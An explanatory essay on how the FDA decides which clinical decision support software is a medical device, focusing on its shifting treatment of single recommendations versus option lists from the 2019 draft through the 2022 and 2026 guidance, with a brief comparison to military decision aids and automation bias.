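# The FDA's distinction between single recommendations and option lists, and its use for military decision aids

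## How US law decides which clinical software is a medical device

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's condition. It ranges from a reminder that a patient is due for a mammogram to a ranked list of treatments for glaucoma. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, oversees only some of this software. Congress set the boundary in 2016, and the FDA has been interpreting it since.

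One disputed factor in whether the FDA regulates clinical software as a medical device is how many recommendations the software makes. A single output is one specific diagnosis, treatment, score or action, while an option list gives the clinician two or more alternatives. In 2022 the FDA treated software that gives a single output as a medical device, partly because people may over-rely on a lone answer. It relaxed that position in January 2026. The distinction may also matter outside medicine, since armed forces have software that makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person.

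### What device status entails

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device by its intended purpose. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's commentary, quotes the central words of the definition, "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. A program that tells a doctor what is wrong with a patient can meet this definition, just as a stethoscope does.

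According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, a device manufacturer's basic duties are to register its establishment, list the device, follow labeling and quality management rules, report incidents and, for many products, go through premarket review. The amount of review depends on risk. Many devices in Class I, which includes tongue depressors and bandages, can go on sale after registration and listing without further authorization, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Medical Device Approval and Regulation in the United States*. The FDA therefore does not examine every regulated device before sale. Moderate-risk products in Class II usually go through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the manufacturer argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III devices, which include pacemakers, generally require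 premarket approval, in which the FDA itself evaluates the product's safety and effectiveness.

The quality rules govern how a company makes its product. They can extend to design validation before production begins, which is a large part of the work for software. Incident reporting applies after the sale. Under the U.S. Code's *Records and reports on devices*, manufacturers must keep the records and make the reports that the FDA reasonably requires by regulation, including reports of deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. A company whose software falls outside the device definition has none of these duties under device law. If a hospital finds that such a tool has been giving bad advice, it can complain to the vendor, but device law does not require the vendor to pass the complaint on.

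Software may still make a single recommendation. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives the example of software that establishes a definitive diagnosis by analyzing medical images. That software is a device, and a company may sell it as one, provided it meets the requirements for devices of that kind. Whether the law regulates software as a device determines whether anyone outside the company has to check the product or be told about its failures.

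### The statute and the FDA's reading of it

The 21st Century Cures Act of 13 December 2016 took five kinds of software function out of the device definition. Four of them cover hospital administration, healthy-lifestyle software, electronic patient records, and the transfer or display of data. The fifth is clinical decision support. Its exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. The FDA divides the provision into four criteria, and a software function must meet all of them:

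1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as the leads and electronics that record an electrocardiogram (ECG).
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
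3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when making a decision about an individual patient.

Software that meets all four criteria is non-device clinical decision support (CDS). The first two criteria concern the software's inputs, the third concerns its output and who receives it, and the fourth concerns whether that person can check the output.

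The statute does not specify a number of recommendations. The FDA interprets Criterion 3 to exclude software that gives a single output, reasoning that software that provides "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" does not support or provide recommendations. Whether the statute's words require this reading is a separate question from whether the reading is good policy.

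The test applies to each function of a product separately. One hospital system might contain a treatment list that is exempt and a sepsis alarm that is a device. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may not regulate the list as a device, but it may consider how the list affects the alarm's safety and effectiveness.

The FDA can bring an exempt function back under device law if it finds that using the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish a proposed order with its reasons and evidence, and allow at least 30 days for public comment. Congress told the agency to consider the likelihood and severity of patient harm if the software fails, how far the software is meant to support clinical judgment, whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice, and who will use the software and where, but did not list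 the number of options on the screen as a factor.

The FDA explains in guidance how it interprets the criteria. This guidance represents the agency's current thinking and, unlike the statute, does not bind the FDA or the public. A company may take a different approach that satisfies the statute and regulations.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a 2026 presentation by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras, dates the first draft of this guidance to December 2017 and a revised draft to September 2019. The first final version followed on 28 September 2022, according to the law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decision-making. The four statutory criteria stayed the same throughout.

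Between regulated and exempt software is a middle category, covered by enforcement discretion, in which the FDA states that it does not intend to enforce requirements that legally apply. The Cures Act expressly preserved the FDA's power to do this. The software is still a device, but in practice its manufacturer is free of the usual duties for as long as the FDA keeps the policy, which it could change without a new act of Congress. The January 2026 relaxation applies enforcement discretion to software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate and that meets the other criteria.

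### A treatment list for atrial fibrillation

Suppose a cardiologist uses software that finds a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, in a patient's record. The diagnosis came from a Holter report, a clinician's account of a recording from a portable heart monitor. The software combines the diagnosis with the patient's age and other conditions and displays a prioritized list, meaning a ranked list of treatment options. The FDA uses almost exactly this tool to illustrate Criterion 3, and its other examples can be used to assess the tool against the remaining three criteria.

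The tool meets Criterion 1 because it works from a written diagnosis and never analyzes the heart recording. A small change in the input would reverse this result. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's document, gives the example of software that diagnoses atrial fibrillation from five successive intervals between heartbeats in Holter data. The FDA treats such a series of measurements as a pattern, so the software is a device. Software that uses the same intervals only to flag a possible irregularity and recommend follow-up testing is also a device.

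The inputs meet Criterion 2 because they count as medical information. One of the FDA's examples of such information is an ECG report on which a clinician has noted signs of atrial fibrillation. The category also includes demographic details, symptoms, certain test results, drug labels and practice guidelines.

The tool passes Criterion 3 because it offers a professional a list of treatments and is not intended to replace or direct the professional's judgment. It can rank the list, putting one drug at the top, and remain exempt. If it showed the same list to the patient, it would fail, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals. It would also fail if it named only one drug, though the FDA might then exercise enforcement discretion.

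Criterion 4 requires the most from the manufacturer. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, intended user, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. For the atrial fibrillation tool, this might mean naming the treatment guideline behind the list, showing which patient details matched which conditions in the guideline, and warning the cardiologist that a kidney test was missing from the record.

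A list without this supporting material does not qualify. The Innolitics transcript reproduces another example, in which software gives a clinician a prioritized list of authorized depression treatments drawn from a database of clinical studies. This software is still a device because the clinician cannot see the full study reports, and the software does not identify which studies best match the patient or show other considerations such as labeling warnings.

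In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A cardiologist planning long-term treatment at a clinic appointment presumably does have time. An emergency version of the tool would be harder to classify, although Faruq and Deoras explained at an FDA town hall in March 2026 that an acute care setting does not automatically make software a device.

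Criterion 4 also depends on whether the manufacturer intends to enable a review. A tool does not become a device because a cardiologist always accepts the top drug without reading further. However, the FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

### Automation bias and military decision aids

The demand for independent review stems from a worry about automation bias, which the FDA defines as the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. The agency distinguishes two kinds of error that can result. A commission error is following incorrect automated advice, as when a doctor withdraws a medicine the patient needs because a drug-interaction checker wrongly reported a conflict with another. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, some software flags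 low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous in patients with low potassium. A doctor who relies on the flag makes an omission error if it fails to appear and they prescribe digoxin without looking at the potassium result.

The FDA includes both kinds of alert among its examples of software that can be exempt. The exemption therefore depends on the clinician having the means to catch a mistake, not on the absence of automation bias.

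The FDA adds that automation bias increases when urgent action is needed, because the user lacks time to consider other information. It cites one paper for this claim, which M.L. Cummings presented at a 2004 conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. An idea that helps shape the regulation of medical software therefore came partly from aerospace research, a field that also studies weapons systems.

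A military decision aid is software that informs or recommends a military decision but does not carry it out. One example would be a program that compares courses of action, the candidate plans that a military staff puts before a commander, and recommends one. A weapon that fires by default is not a decision aid. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of the US Army's Patriot air defense system were operating in automatic mode when one of them shot down a British Tornado. In that mode, Breaking Defense reports, Patriot fired on incoming threats unless a human overrode it. A second Patriot launch brought down a US Navy F-18 after the Army had introduced measures to put humans firmly in control, so that case is closer to a decision aid.

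People who study such systems describe a problem much like the FDA's. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* uses Patriot and the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as examples of how automated recommendations can confuse or mislead operators. It argues that no algorithm can anticipate every situation. John Hawley, whose work on Patriot goes back more than 35 years, argued in a 2017 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that the lessons of older automation still apply to newer systems. Several of those lessons concern the role that automation leaves for the human, which he considers difficult to prepare for and to perform.

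A commander who receives one recommended course of action is in a similar position to a doctor who receives the name of one drug. Both are formally free to reject the advice but may lack the time or information to see what is wrong with it. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a list would serve the commander better, and whether software that gives a single answer should face stricter checks. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not settle either question, because software for planning military operations is not intended to diagnose or treat disease and so falls outside the FDA's authority over devices.

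## Why the FDA treated a single output differently in 2022

Criterion 3 covers software intended for "supporting or providing recommendations", and a single recommendation fits that wording. The FDA read it that way in its draft guidance of September 2019, which gave examples of software that made one suggestion and was not a device. In the final guidance of September 2022, the FDA reversed its position and classified tools that name one treatment as devices, even if the clinician could check the basis of the answer. It based the change on a claim about how people behave when a computer gives them only one option.

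### Informing and driving care in the 2019 draft

The draft used a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which the FDA belongs to. The forum published the scheme in 2014 to help regulators and manufacturers sort medical software by risk, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's information matters to the decision about that patient.

The scheme has three categories for how software's information is used in care. Software informs care if it sets out options or gathers relevant facts without triggering any action soon. It drives care if clinicians will use its output to guide the next test or treatment, for instance by triaging patients or identifying early signs of a disease. It treats or diagnoses if its output leads to immediate or near-term action, for instance through a connection to equipment that delivers a therapy. The FDA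 equated Criterion 3 with informing care, so software that drove care, or that treated or diagnosed, went beyond a recommendation and remained a device.

Under the draft, the number of answers software gave did not affect whether it was exempt. One exempt example suggested an approved chemotherapy for patients who carry a BRCA mutation, a genetic change that raises the risk of some cancers. Another used the Parkland formula, a standard equation, to calculate the volume of intravenous fluid for a burn patient from the area of burned skin. A third suggested a test for an enzyme deficiency before a doctor started a patient on an antimalarial drug. In each case, the software had to show the clinician the basis for its suggestion, such as a guideline, a drug label or the formula itself.

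Under the draft, whether software was a device therefore often depended on Criterion 4, which requires that the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. One of the FDA's examples was a machine-learning tool that identified hospitalized diabetic patients at increased risk of heart and circulatory problems after surgery. The tool was a device because nobody had explained its logic or inputs to the user. The FDA added that the same tool would be exempt from device regulation if the manufacturer explained them, even though the FDA classed the situation as critical.

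The weak point was the line between software that informs care and software that drives it. Under the forum's definitions, software drives care if it gives enhanced support to the safe and effective use of medicines. A drug-interaction checker seems to do that, yet the FDA listed one as an example of exempt software. The FDA received 67 sets of comments on the draft, and according to its slides for an October 2022 webinar, commenters wanted help with this distinction. The FDA explained in the Federal Register notice for the final guidance that it had removed the forum's risk categories in response to comments.

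The final guidance also dropped a proposal not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk devices. The draft would have applied this enforcement discretion to software that informed doctors about non-serious conditions, such as seasonal allergies, even if the doctor could not see the basis of the advice. The final guidance instead pointed to the FDA's other digital health policies.

### From a single answer to a device

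In place of the scheme, the FDA considered two factors under Criterion 3: the level of software automation and the time-critical nature of the decision. Level of automation usually means how much of a task a machine performs, from supplying information to acting alone. In the 2022 guidance it mostly came down to whether the software gave the clinician a specific answer or a set of options. The argument runs as follows:

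1. A user who sees one answer is more likely to accept it as correct than a user who sees a list of options or complete information.
2. Having accepted it, the user is less likely to seek out other information, including information that would show the answer to be wrong.
3. The software has then directed the user to an action and substituted for the user's judgment.
4. Software that directs judgment does not support or provide recommendations in the sense of Criterion 3, so it is a device.

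The first two steps are claims about human behavior, which experiments could confirm or refute. The others interpret a statute.

The best argument for the rule is that Criterion 4 leaves a gap. A manufacturer can supply the guideline, studies and patient data behind a recommendation, but the doctor may never open them. The concern about automation bias is that doctors will accept advice they could have checked. Requiring options builds a safeguard into the output itself. A cardiologist who is shown five treatments needs some reason to choose one over the others, but can follow a single recommendation without comparing anything.

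A list also gives the doctor a better chance than a single recommendation of catching the software's mistake. For example, a patient's record might omit a bleeding problem that the patient mentioned to the cardiologist at the last appointment, leading the software to favor the wrong drug. Seeing a safer drug second on the list may remind the cardiologist of that conversation.

Another argument for the distinction, which the FDA did not make, is practical. Whether software drives care depends partly on how clinicians use it, which may be hard to predict before they have it. But a regulator can usually see from a demonstration whether the software names one drug or several. A mistaken classification also does limited harm, since device status does not prohibit a product.

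The third step is the hardest to defend. The statute is about what software is intended to do, and a company may intend its single answer as advice that a doctor is free to reject. The FDA inferred the purpose from the form of the output, interpreting a specific output as intended to direct the professional to take a specific action. That inference is easier to accept for an instruction to give a particular drug than for an estimate of risk, which leaves the doctor to decide what to do.

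The FDA's other concern about automation bias was time pressure, so software intended for time-critical decisions failed Criterion 3 even if it gave a list of options. Software that recommended a single drug failed even if the doctor had a week to decide. The FDA applied the same concern about time under Criterion 4, so an emergency tool could fail both criteria.

At the webinar, Jessica Paulsen, a division director in the FDA's Office of Cardiovascular Devices, explained Criterion 3 in nearly the same terms as the guidance. Her explanation in the FDA transcript added no further evidence that users accept a single output more readily.

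### Which outputs passed and which failed

The FDA's main example was the atrial fibrillation tool, whose prioritized list of treatments met Criterion 3. The FDA contrasted it with software that outputs a specific treatment, which failed the criterion because the professional might accept that treatment as the best course even when it was not. Both tools could use the same record and guideline and favor the same drug, but only the first would also show the doctor the alternatives.

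The FDA's cancer examples are an even closer pair. Both tools use the patient's diagnosis and a pathologist-confirmed biopsy result, but one lists the approved chemotherapy drugs for that type of cancer and the other identifies a single approved drug. The FDA called only the second tool a device. It gave no other reason for doing so, and did not describe the decision as time-critical.

| Kind of output | Met Criterion 3 in 2022 | Failed Criterion 3 in 2022 |
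|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A list or prioritized list of treatments | A specific treatment, or a treatment plan for a specific patient's condition |
| Follow-up | A list of next steps, such as more frequent visits or a referral for a patient with prediabetes | A specific follow-up directive |
| Diagnosis | A list or prioritized list of diagnostic options | A specific diagnosis, or a risk score for a specific condition |
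| Warnings | A notice that two prescribed drugs interact | A time-critical alarm for a condition such as sepsis or stroke |

Offering a list of options did not exempt a tool that failed another criterion. For example, if software analyzed a medical image to produce a prioritized list of possible diagnoses, the FDA classed it as a device because of the image analysis.

The FDA counted a risk probability for a specific disease, or even a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one, as a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output. Software that identified patients with possible opioid addiction therefore failed Criterion 3. In the 2019 draft, the FDA had called a similar tool a device because its inputs were unexplained. After 2022, such a tool would have been a device even if its inputs were explained. The diabetic surgery tool from the draft would probably have failed Criterion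 3 too, since its output was also a finding about one kind of risk.

The FDA did not explain in detail why it grouped scores with directives. It probably did so because a score for one disease draws the doctor's attention to that disease and offers no other diagnosis to weigh against it. However, a score does not select an action, so the argument that relying on it amounts to being directed by it is weaker than it is for a named drug.

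In the FDA's view, software could direct a treatment decision even if a doctor had the final say. The FDA gave the example of software that uses scans to create a radiation therapy plan for a professional to review. It failed Criterion 3 because the plan was a specific treatment directive, and it also failed the first two criteria because it used scans.

However, the FDA accepted some software outputs that give only one message. These included notices that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain kind of beta blocker, a class of heart drug; reminders that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test; and alerts that advise a doctor to discontinue a redundant test order. The FDA grouped them under headings such as contraindication notices and reminders for preventive care, but did not say how they differed from a specific output or directive. One plausible difference is that they apply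 a known rule to a narrow question or to an order the doctor has already placed, and do not choose among treatments. The 2022 position was therefore stricter about selecting a diagnosis or treatment than about single messages in general.

Software could do a good deal of selecting and still pass. In another example, an allergy tool identified the class of over-the-counter drug likely to be most effective for a patient, then listed the available medications in that class. The FDA counted this as a prioritized list, even though the software had already chosen the class and the doctor chose only among products within it. Rankings raise a related difficulty, since the order of a list can steer the reader.

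The 2022 guidance widened regulation overall. McDermott's *FDA Issues Long-Awaited Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022), a law firm's alert to clients published two days later, described it as a signal that more of these products would count as devices, including many that had previously seemed exempt. The BRCA example fits that reading, because a tool suggesting one chemotherapy based on a guideline was exempt in the 2019 draft, while a tool identifying one chemotherapy was a device in 2022.

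### The footnote to Cummings

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA stated that a user is more likely to accept a single output as correct. Directly after that sentence, it cited Cummings's 2004 paper, "Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems", which deals with time-critical decision support in aviation and military systems. The FDA did not describe any experiment from the paper or give a figure for how much more often people accept a single answer than the top item on a list.

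The FDA's wording was inconsistent. It first wrote that automation bias "may be more likely" when software provides a single output instead of a list or complete information. In the next sentence, which has the footnote, it wrote that the user "is more likely" to accept that output, with nothing in between to justify the added confidence.

The passage contains three claims, and each needs different evidence. To show that people over-rely on automated advice, a researcher can compare people who receive faulty advice with people who work unaided. To show that urgency makes this worse, the researcher has to vary the time available. To test the claim about single outputs, the researcher has to give some people one recommendation and others a list, with the same supporting information and the same time to decide, then measure how often each group follows bad advice and how much other information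 it consults. Evidence that people trust a computer too much does not show that they would trust it less if it offered three options.

Judged by its subject, Cummings's paper is most relevant to the FDA's claim about urgency. It applies to the unhurried choice of a chemotherapy drug only if a tendency found under time pressure persists without it. A missile crew with seconds to act may accept a computer's answer because there is no time to do anything else. An oncologist has time to read the guideline, order another test or ask a colleague. The oncologist may still over-rely on the software, but lack of time would not be the reason.

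The FDA's sentence also lists two remedies for automation bias, a list of options "or complete information for the user to consider", but the FDA accepted only the first in its rule. A tool that named one cancer drug failed Criterion 3 even if it showed the doctor every study behind the choice. To justify that result, the FDA would need evidence that a single answer still misleads people who have full information. In January 2026 the FDA deleted the sentence about single outputs but kept the citation, which now follows the term "automation bias".

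The footnote therefore supports the single-output rule much less than its position in the text suggests. The FDA could still reasonably act on a plausible risk before anyone had measured it, especially since the consequence was regulation and not a ban. But the 2022 guidance did not cite the experiments needed to tell whether the risk is real and large enough to justify treating a recommendation of one drug differently from a list of three.

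## Objections to counting options and the FDA's 2026 revision

On 6 February 2023, just over four months after the FDA issued its final guidance, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the agency to withdraw it. The coalition's members include software developers, health care providers, payers, clinical societies and patient advocates. Fox's *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* reports that the coalition wanted a new version to make clear that software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment pathway. MedTech Dive reported that the coalition also wanted the FDA to state that supporting a time-critical decision would not automatically make software a device.

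### What the statute says about recommendations

The coalition accused the FDA of disregarding the plain language of the Cures Act. Criterion 3 refers to recommendations without setting a minimum number. A program that suggests one drug to a cardiologist has made a recommendation in the ordinary sense of the word. The Act's use of the plural is weak evidence for a minimum, because a program that makes one recommendation per patient makes thousands across all its patients.

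Critics can add that Congress already dealt with over-reliance in Criterion 4. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the coalition had long argued that transparency should mark the limit of the FDA's authority. The coalition reasons that if doctors can see how the software reached its answer and can reach their own, any mistake is a matter for state medical boards. On this view, the FDA added a second safeguard that Congress never asked for. The coalition also claims that its lobbying led to the wording of the exemption, so it knows the Act's history well but is not a neutral source on it.

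The FDA can reply that an order is not a recommendation. Even Senator Bill Cassidy, a prominent critic, accepts this distinction in the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), which describes the exempt software as supplementing a provider's care without directing it. The dispute is over whether naming one drug, which the doctor may reject, amounts to direction. The text favors the critics, because a doctor who asks a colleague what to prescribe and hears one name has received a recommendation.

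The critics' procedural complaints depend on their being right about the statute. The petition accused the FDA of an "end run" around the process for bringing exempt software back under device law, which requires a finding about serious harm and a chance for public comment. Cassidy likewise objected that the FDA had expanded its authority without showing that these tools were likely to cause serious harm. But that process applies to software that meets all four criteria. If single-output software never met Criterion 3, the FDA did not need to use the process to regulate it.

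Their complaint about consultation is stronger. The FDA took comments on the 2019 draft, but Enzyme's *CDS Coalition Seeks to Reverse FDA Final Guidance for CDS* (2023), a vendor's commentary, notes that the final guidance departed drastically from it. The draft had treated several single suggestions as exempt, so companies had little reason to comment on a rule against single suggestions.

In a letter dated 17 April 2024, Cassidy asked what evidence on automation bias the FDA had reviewed and whether the agency had any reports of harm to patients, but he did not mention single recommendations. His questions were good ones, given that the FDA had cited only one paper on automation bias. The coalition went further and claimed that the FDA's own record showed no public health problem to solve.

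However, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. In a December 2024 report on non-device software, the FDA found more benefits than risks but acknowledged that adverse events may be undercounted because nobody has to report them, according to Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026).

The FDA had 180 days to respond to the petition, but that period ended in August 2023 without a decision. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the lawyer who had filed it, then studied how long the agency usually takes and concluded in JD Supra's *Unpacking Averages* that he might well die before he heard back. By then Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, had filed or was preparing a second petition, which BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* describes as based on the First Amendment.

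### Artificial choice

The main practical objection concerns patients for whom the evidence favors one treatment. The law firm Frier Levitt summarizes the complaint as being that the FDA forced developers to build artificial choice into their tools. Suppose a guideline recommends one drug for a patient and advises against the others. In 2022, software that displayed only that drug was a device. A developer could try to avoid this by also listing some of the other drugs, but the doctor would then have to read and reject options that the guideline advises against, and might choose one of them when in a hurry.

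Padding would also weaken the argument for lists. The FDA hoped that alternatives would make doctors compare treatments. If the alternatives are usually poor, doctors may learn to take the first item without reading the rest.

In late 2024, seven members of the House of Representatives raised the problem in a letter to Michelle Tarver, the new head of the FDA's device center. According to Fox in *Lawmakers ask CDRH to revisit its CDS guidance*, they explained that tools often give a single recommendation because their users have decided that practice guidelines leave only one appropriate option. Requiring several recommendations would seem to make much of the software in use ineligible for the exemption. The lawmakers added that many health care organizations run hundreds of such tools and need to know which ones are devices.

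A defender of the 2022 rule could answer that nobody had to add bad options, because a company could keep its single recommendation and comply with device law. That answer is reasonable for a large vendor with one product, but less so for a hospital that writes its own alerts. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health record systems, told the FDA in December 2022 that hospitals often create and configure these alerts themselves, and argued that it was unclear who would then have to comply.

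There is little evidence that developers padded their lists. Neither Cassidy's letter nor the press accounts of the petition and the House letter identify a product that gained extra options to escape regulation. Thompson said companies had to decide whether to follow the guidance or the statute, and he thought the petition would help those that followed their own reading of the statute to show good faith. Those companies might not have changed their products at all.

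Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to find heart conditions in ECG data, told MedTech Dive that the guidance's added clarity was helpful. The artificial-choice objection is a plausible prediction about incentives, but its supporters have not shown how often it came true.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its revision without seeking public comment. Commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, which Mondaq republished, calls the lack of consultation unusual for changes of this size. The coalition had made much the same complaint about the 2022 version, though this time the changes were in its favor.

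| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A specific output or directive | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails Criterion 3 |
| Software with only one clinically appropriate option | No exception | Enforcement discretion, if the software meets the other criteria |
| Claim that users are more likely to accept a single output | Included under Criterion 3 | Deleted |
| Risk score or probability for a specific condition | Listed as failing Criterion 3 | Wording deleted; enforcement discretion for some scores |
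| Level of automation | Considered under Criterion 3 | Considered under Criterion 4 |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail Criteria 3 and 4 | Fail Criterion 4 |

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. The agency has not accepted the critics' reading of the statute and still holds that a specific output is not a recommendation. However, it does not intend to enforce device requirements where "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The coalition had asked for an exemption, but the FDA instead adopted an enforcement policy that it can withdraw.

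The revision also weakens the support for the FDA's reading of Criterion 3. In 2022, the agency explained that it equated a single answer with direction because people would probably accept that answer. The 2026 guidance keeps the conclusion without the explanation. The new position is, as FDA Law Blog puts it, "a bit confusing". If naming one drug directs the doctor because the output is specific, the output is just as specific when no other drug is suitable. The exception for such cases is a sensible way to avoid artificial choices, but it is hard to derive from the statute.

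The FDA now considers automation bias under Criterion 4, where it looks at the level of automation and the time available when deciding whether a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation. In 2022, "level of automation" mostly meant the number of answers, and the FDA has not explained what it means under Criterion 4. The agency could perhaps still count a single output against a product, but it would have to show why seeing one drug makes it harder for a doctor to check the evidence.

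Moving time pressure out of Criterion 3 changes less than it seems to, because software for a critical, time-sensitive decision still fails Criterion 4. A stroke alarm, for example, was a device before the revision and remains one. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) nevertheless describes the move as giving developers more flexibility.

One new example may matter more than the change in wording. In 2022, the FDA considered software a device if it used a diagnosis and biopsy result to identify a single approved chemotherapy drug. The 2026 list of devices omits that tool, and the list of exempt software now includes one that uses the same kind of information to tell a professional that a patient is in the group for which the FDA approved a particular chemotherapy drug. Faruq and Deoras confirmed at the March 2026 town hall that this second tool meets Criterion 3, so it does not need enforcement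 discretion.

The two tools could display the same drug name, but the newer one seems to report only that the patient matches the drug's labeling, leaving open whether to prescribe it. Developers may find this useful, since rewording "give drug A" as "this patient is eligible for drug A" could move a product from unenforced regulation to full exemption. It is unclear whether a busy oncologist would treat the two messages differently.

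### Three pairs of examples

The FDA illustrates the new policy with seven kinds of software that it would leave alone, each paired with at least one variant that it would regulate. At the town hall, Deoras went through six of the seven and explained which criterion each variant fails.

In the first of three useful pairs, a tool recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospitalizations and previous antibiotic use. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for it. If the tool also analyzes spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose a bacterial infection, it fails Criterion 1 and the FDA will regulate it. Both versions name one drug, so the different result comes from the type of input rather than the number of options.

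Deoras described the tool as falling under the policy "assuming" that it has one clinically appropriate output and meets the other criteria, so this example does not show that the choice of an antibiotic usually has only one appropriate answer. Two antibiotics might both suit a patient, with one cheaper and the other easier to take. The FDA does not explain how the software should handle that case.

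The first cardiovascular tool predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide, a substance that can indicate strain on the heart. It falls under enforcement discretion. A version that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours remains a regulated device because, Deoras explained, the professional would not have enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. He added that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not always fail Criterion 4. The test is how much time the decision allows, which can differ from how far ahead the software predicts. If the software predicts in the morning that a problem will occur that night, a doctor may still have time to check the patient's record.

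The FDA does not always make that time clear. Its examples of devices also include a tool that uses measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether a heart failure patient will need to go to hospital. The FDA gives time-critical decision-making as one reason, but the example includes no deadline. A developer would struggle to tell from these cases whether a seven-day forecast is acceptable.

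In the third pair, one tool assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon, based on their history, symptom duration and documented clinical findings. This tool falls under enforcement discretion. A tool that recommends pathways for acute back pain caused by trauma or another emergency does not, because the patient may need immediate treatment.

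The chronic pain tool selects one of at least two pathways for each patient, so "only one option" must mean one appropriate option for that patient, even though the condition allows several. This makes the policy useful to many more products, but it also requires the developer to be right about every patient for whom the software hides the other pathway. Some patients with chronic pain could reasonably either see a surgeon or wait, and they would benefit most from seeing both choices.

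### Risk scores and language models at the town hall

Someone asked at the town hall whether software that gives a single risk score is exempt under Criterion 3 or is a device subject to enforcement discretion. Deoras answered that such software falls under enforcement discretion if "providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate" and it meets the other criteria. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates For Digital Health And Wellness* notes that the FDA had also removed the 2022 wording that excluded risk scores from the exemption.

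Deoras's answer is slightly looser than the guidance, under which the condition is that only one option is appropriate. Several drugs may be appropriate for a patient even if it is also appropriate for software to suggest just one. The looser wording works for a risk score, because a patient has one estimated risk and two more numbers would not help. But if the FDA applied that wording to treatments, the condition would exclude very little.

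Deoras also answered a question about large language models. He said that software using one may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. He set no separate standard for these models and referred developers to the guidance's general recommendations on software and labeling.

He did not discuss how to count a language model's options. A doctor can ask the same model for the best antibiotic and get one name, or ask for five candidates and get a list, so the number of options depends partly on the question. Because intended use matters under the law, a developer might have to design the product to offer several options unless only one is suitable, however the doctor words the question.

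### Who decides that only one option is appropriate

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. Hardian Health suggests that the FDA still expects a list but accepts that some lists will have one item. This is a good summary, but it does not explain how a manufacturer would justify leaving out other options.

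The phrase could mean that every alternative would be unacceptable, for example because of an allergy, or that a guideline prefers one treatment even though many doctors would reasonably choose another. The FDA's examples support both readings. Diagnostic software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", a fairly strict standard. But the policy also covers software that creates a treatment plan for cognitive impairment based partly on the patient's preferences, and it is hard to believe that only one such plan is ever appropriate.

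For example, suppose the developer of the atrial fibrillation tool decides to display only the top drug from its ranked list. If the software found four other suitable drugs, the developer cannot easily claim that only one was appropriate. Under the looser meaning, the developer could argue that it is enough for the guideline to rank the first drug above the rest.

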